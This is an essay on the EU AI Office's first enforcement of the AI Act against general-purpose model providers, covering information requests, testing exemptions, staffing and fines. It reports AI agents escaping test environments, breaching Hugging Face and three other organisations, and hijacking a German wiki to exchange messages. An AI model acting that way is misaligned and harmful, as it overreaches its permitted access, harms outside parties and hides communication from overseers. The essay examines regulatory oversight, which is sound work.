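Reports disagree about when the Commission first used these powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, gives 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission had asked dozens of companies for information by 1 September. But Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests in October.

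The first requests went out in August. The public probably learned in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that Virkkunen described the requests in speeches on 9 and 14 October, and the topics were the same as in August. A second round in October is also possible, because Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted more detail about particular incidents at the two companies.

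In its August requests, the Commission asked companies how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about Article 55. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It did not send the security questions to every provider. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

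### Agents that left their test environments

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Ten days later, Anthropic said its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (McNeil, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). Both cases involved agents, AI systems that can take actions such as running programs. The European Commission considers that the Act's rules for general-purpose models also apply to agents.

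Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

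OpenAI has also filed an incident report about another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. The incident happened in the spring, but the spokesperson would not say when OpenAI sent the report, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met its duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

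### Whether the Act covers testing

The two companies may be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply, whatever the quality of their safeguards. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) quotes recital 97, under which the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for "research, development and prototyping activities" before they go on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters points to another exemption, in Article 2(8), for testing before a product goes on the market, and concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

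Such exemptions make sense in product-safety law. A prototype toy that never leaves the workshop can't choke a customer's child, so the rules need not apply until the manufacturer wants to sell it. But an AI agent can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, and the victims of these incidents were not the developers' customers. This is a reason to change the exemption, but it doesn't show that the current exemption covers less than its wording suggests.

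DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* makes a better argument for applying the present law. It points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The research exemption in recital 97 is for models used before they go on the market, which weakens any reply from OpenAI that this particular test was research.

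The Commission has a harder case when the model was not yet on sale. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The companies could answer that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models as the Act defines them, and that an unreleased research model does not meet the definition.

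The Commission might not need to win that argument. Under Recital 97, the Act's obligations apply once a provider puts the model on the market. If a model escaped from a test in June and went on sale in September, the provider would have to consider the escape when it assessed the released model's risks. The Commission could then ask for the test records without claiming that the test itself broke the law. This approach would not help with a model that the provider never releases.

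No court has settled the question, so a provider would be sensible to keep records of internal tests as though the Act applied to them, including how it isolated the model and who could stop it. It will need much of this information anyway if it releases the model.

### How well providers comply

The incidents concern two companies, and there is little systematic evidence about other companies. Summaries of training content should be the easiest documents to check, because the law requires providers to publish them, but Euractiv reports that many developers have provided little or no information. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

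This is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show what share of models comply. Euractiv gives no total number of models, and the Commission chose the companies partly because something was missing. Some summaries may also be lawfully missing until August 2027, because the models were released before the duty applied. A researcher could measure compliance by adapting the method of the cookie studies. They would list the models that providers have released in the EU since August 2025, look for each model's summary and check which parts of the Commission's template it fills in. This wouldn't show whether the summaries are true.

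The December 2025 study of safety frameworks examined 12 companies in the same way but scored only what they had written. The Commission says, without giving figures, that most relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it.

### Speed and staffing

The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after gaining its powers, but a request is only the start of a case, and the GDPR cases against companies such as Meta and Deutsche Wohnen took between three and eight years. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against large platforms within months of that law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year.

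The AI Act's procedural rules allow much longer delays. The Commission normally has five years from a breach to impose a fine, but each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A breach that ended in September 2026 could therefore lead to a fine in 2036, when the model would probably be as outdated as the Facebook tokens were when the Irish authority ruled on them. Interim measures and binding commitments are the Commission's best ways to act while a model is still in use.

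Staffing will affect how often the AI Office can use its powers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. If 5 to 15 companies have the duties for systemic risk, as the Code's drafters assumed, the unit has about two to seven people per company, and a company may release several models a year. McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, though it is unclear how many will evaluate models. According to Christoph, the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

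The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These advisers add expertise but can't replace permanent staff who follow a company from one model to the next. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

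### Saying what would be enough

Data protection authorities have usually been reluctant to say which measure is right. The AI Office's first requests indicate which safeguards it cares about, but not what level of protection it expects. For example, it asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A provider can infer that containment matters, but not whether it must disconnect every test from the internet or how long an expert should spend trying to break out of the test environment.

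Binding commitments could let the Commission avoid naming measures here too, because the provider proposes the commitments. After an incident, a provider might promise to test its most capable agents only on isolated computers and to have an outside team try to break the isolation twice a year. If the Commission published that commitment, other providers would learn what it had accepted, much as French website owners learned from CNIL's fines that they needed a refuse button. If it kept the commitment confidential, each provider would have to negotiate without knowing what the others had agreed.

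### Acting before harm

The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without waiting for an incident. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter on enforcement, urged regulators to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models instead of waiting for something to go wrong. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Touzet says the first three to six months will probably "set the tone for years". The August requests partly follow Touzet's advice, because they went to companies that had reported no escape. But the only formal investigations reported so far concern models that had already caused harm.

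Judging a design after harm risks hindsight bias. In the Bulgarian case, the EU Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. That ruling does not bind the Commission under the AI Act, but a fine requires intent or negligence, so an escape alone should not be enough to justify one. The Commission would have to show what the company knew about its agents' abilities and which containment measures were reasonable at the time.

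The Commission is in a better position to do this than the EDPB was in the TikTok case, where the Board lacked evidence about which age checks had been available three years earlier. The AI Office can request test records and internal assessments within weeks of an incident, and the Commission can fine a company that withholds them.

### What a single enforcer changes

Under the GDPR, national authorities have given conflicting advice on matters as simple as the buttons on a cookie banner. Providers of general-purpose models deal with one enforcer, the AI Office, wherever they are based. The Office can also compare companies directly, for example by running the same unpublished test on ten providers' models, with access that no outside researcher has.

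The test would still need a pass mark. If one model completed 3% of the steps in a simulated attack on a power station and another completed 12%, the AI Office would know which was more capable, but neither the Act nor the Code specifies what percentage would be too high.

Access to one model also reveals little about how a company treats its other models. The AI Office could test a released chatbot for a month without learning how well the company isolates the unreleased agent in its laboratory. To learn that, it needs the company's records and people willing to talk. DIGITAL SME observes that almost everything known about the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI itself. The AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build on someone else's model. The company that makes the chest-scan tool could use that channel if its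 supplier refused to provide the documentation that Article 53 requires.

A single enforcer also has nobody to correct it when it is too lenient. In the Instagram case, objections from other authorities led to an additional finding against Meta. The AI Office must consult a board of member state representatives before it evaluates a model, but no other authority can make the Commission open a case or add a finding. The EU Court of Justice can increase a fine only if the Commission has imposed one.

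Concentrating enforcement in the Commission also concentrates political pressure on it. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most companies with the most capable models are American, and the Commission will decide whether to fine them while negotiating with the United States on trade.
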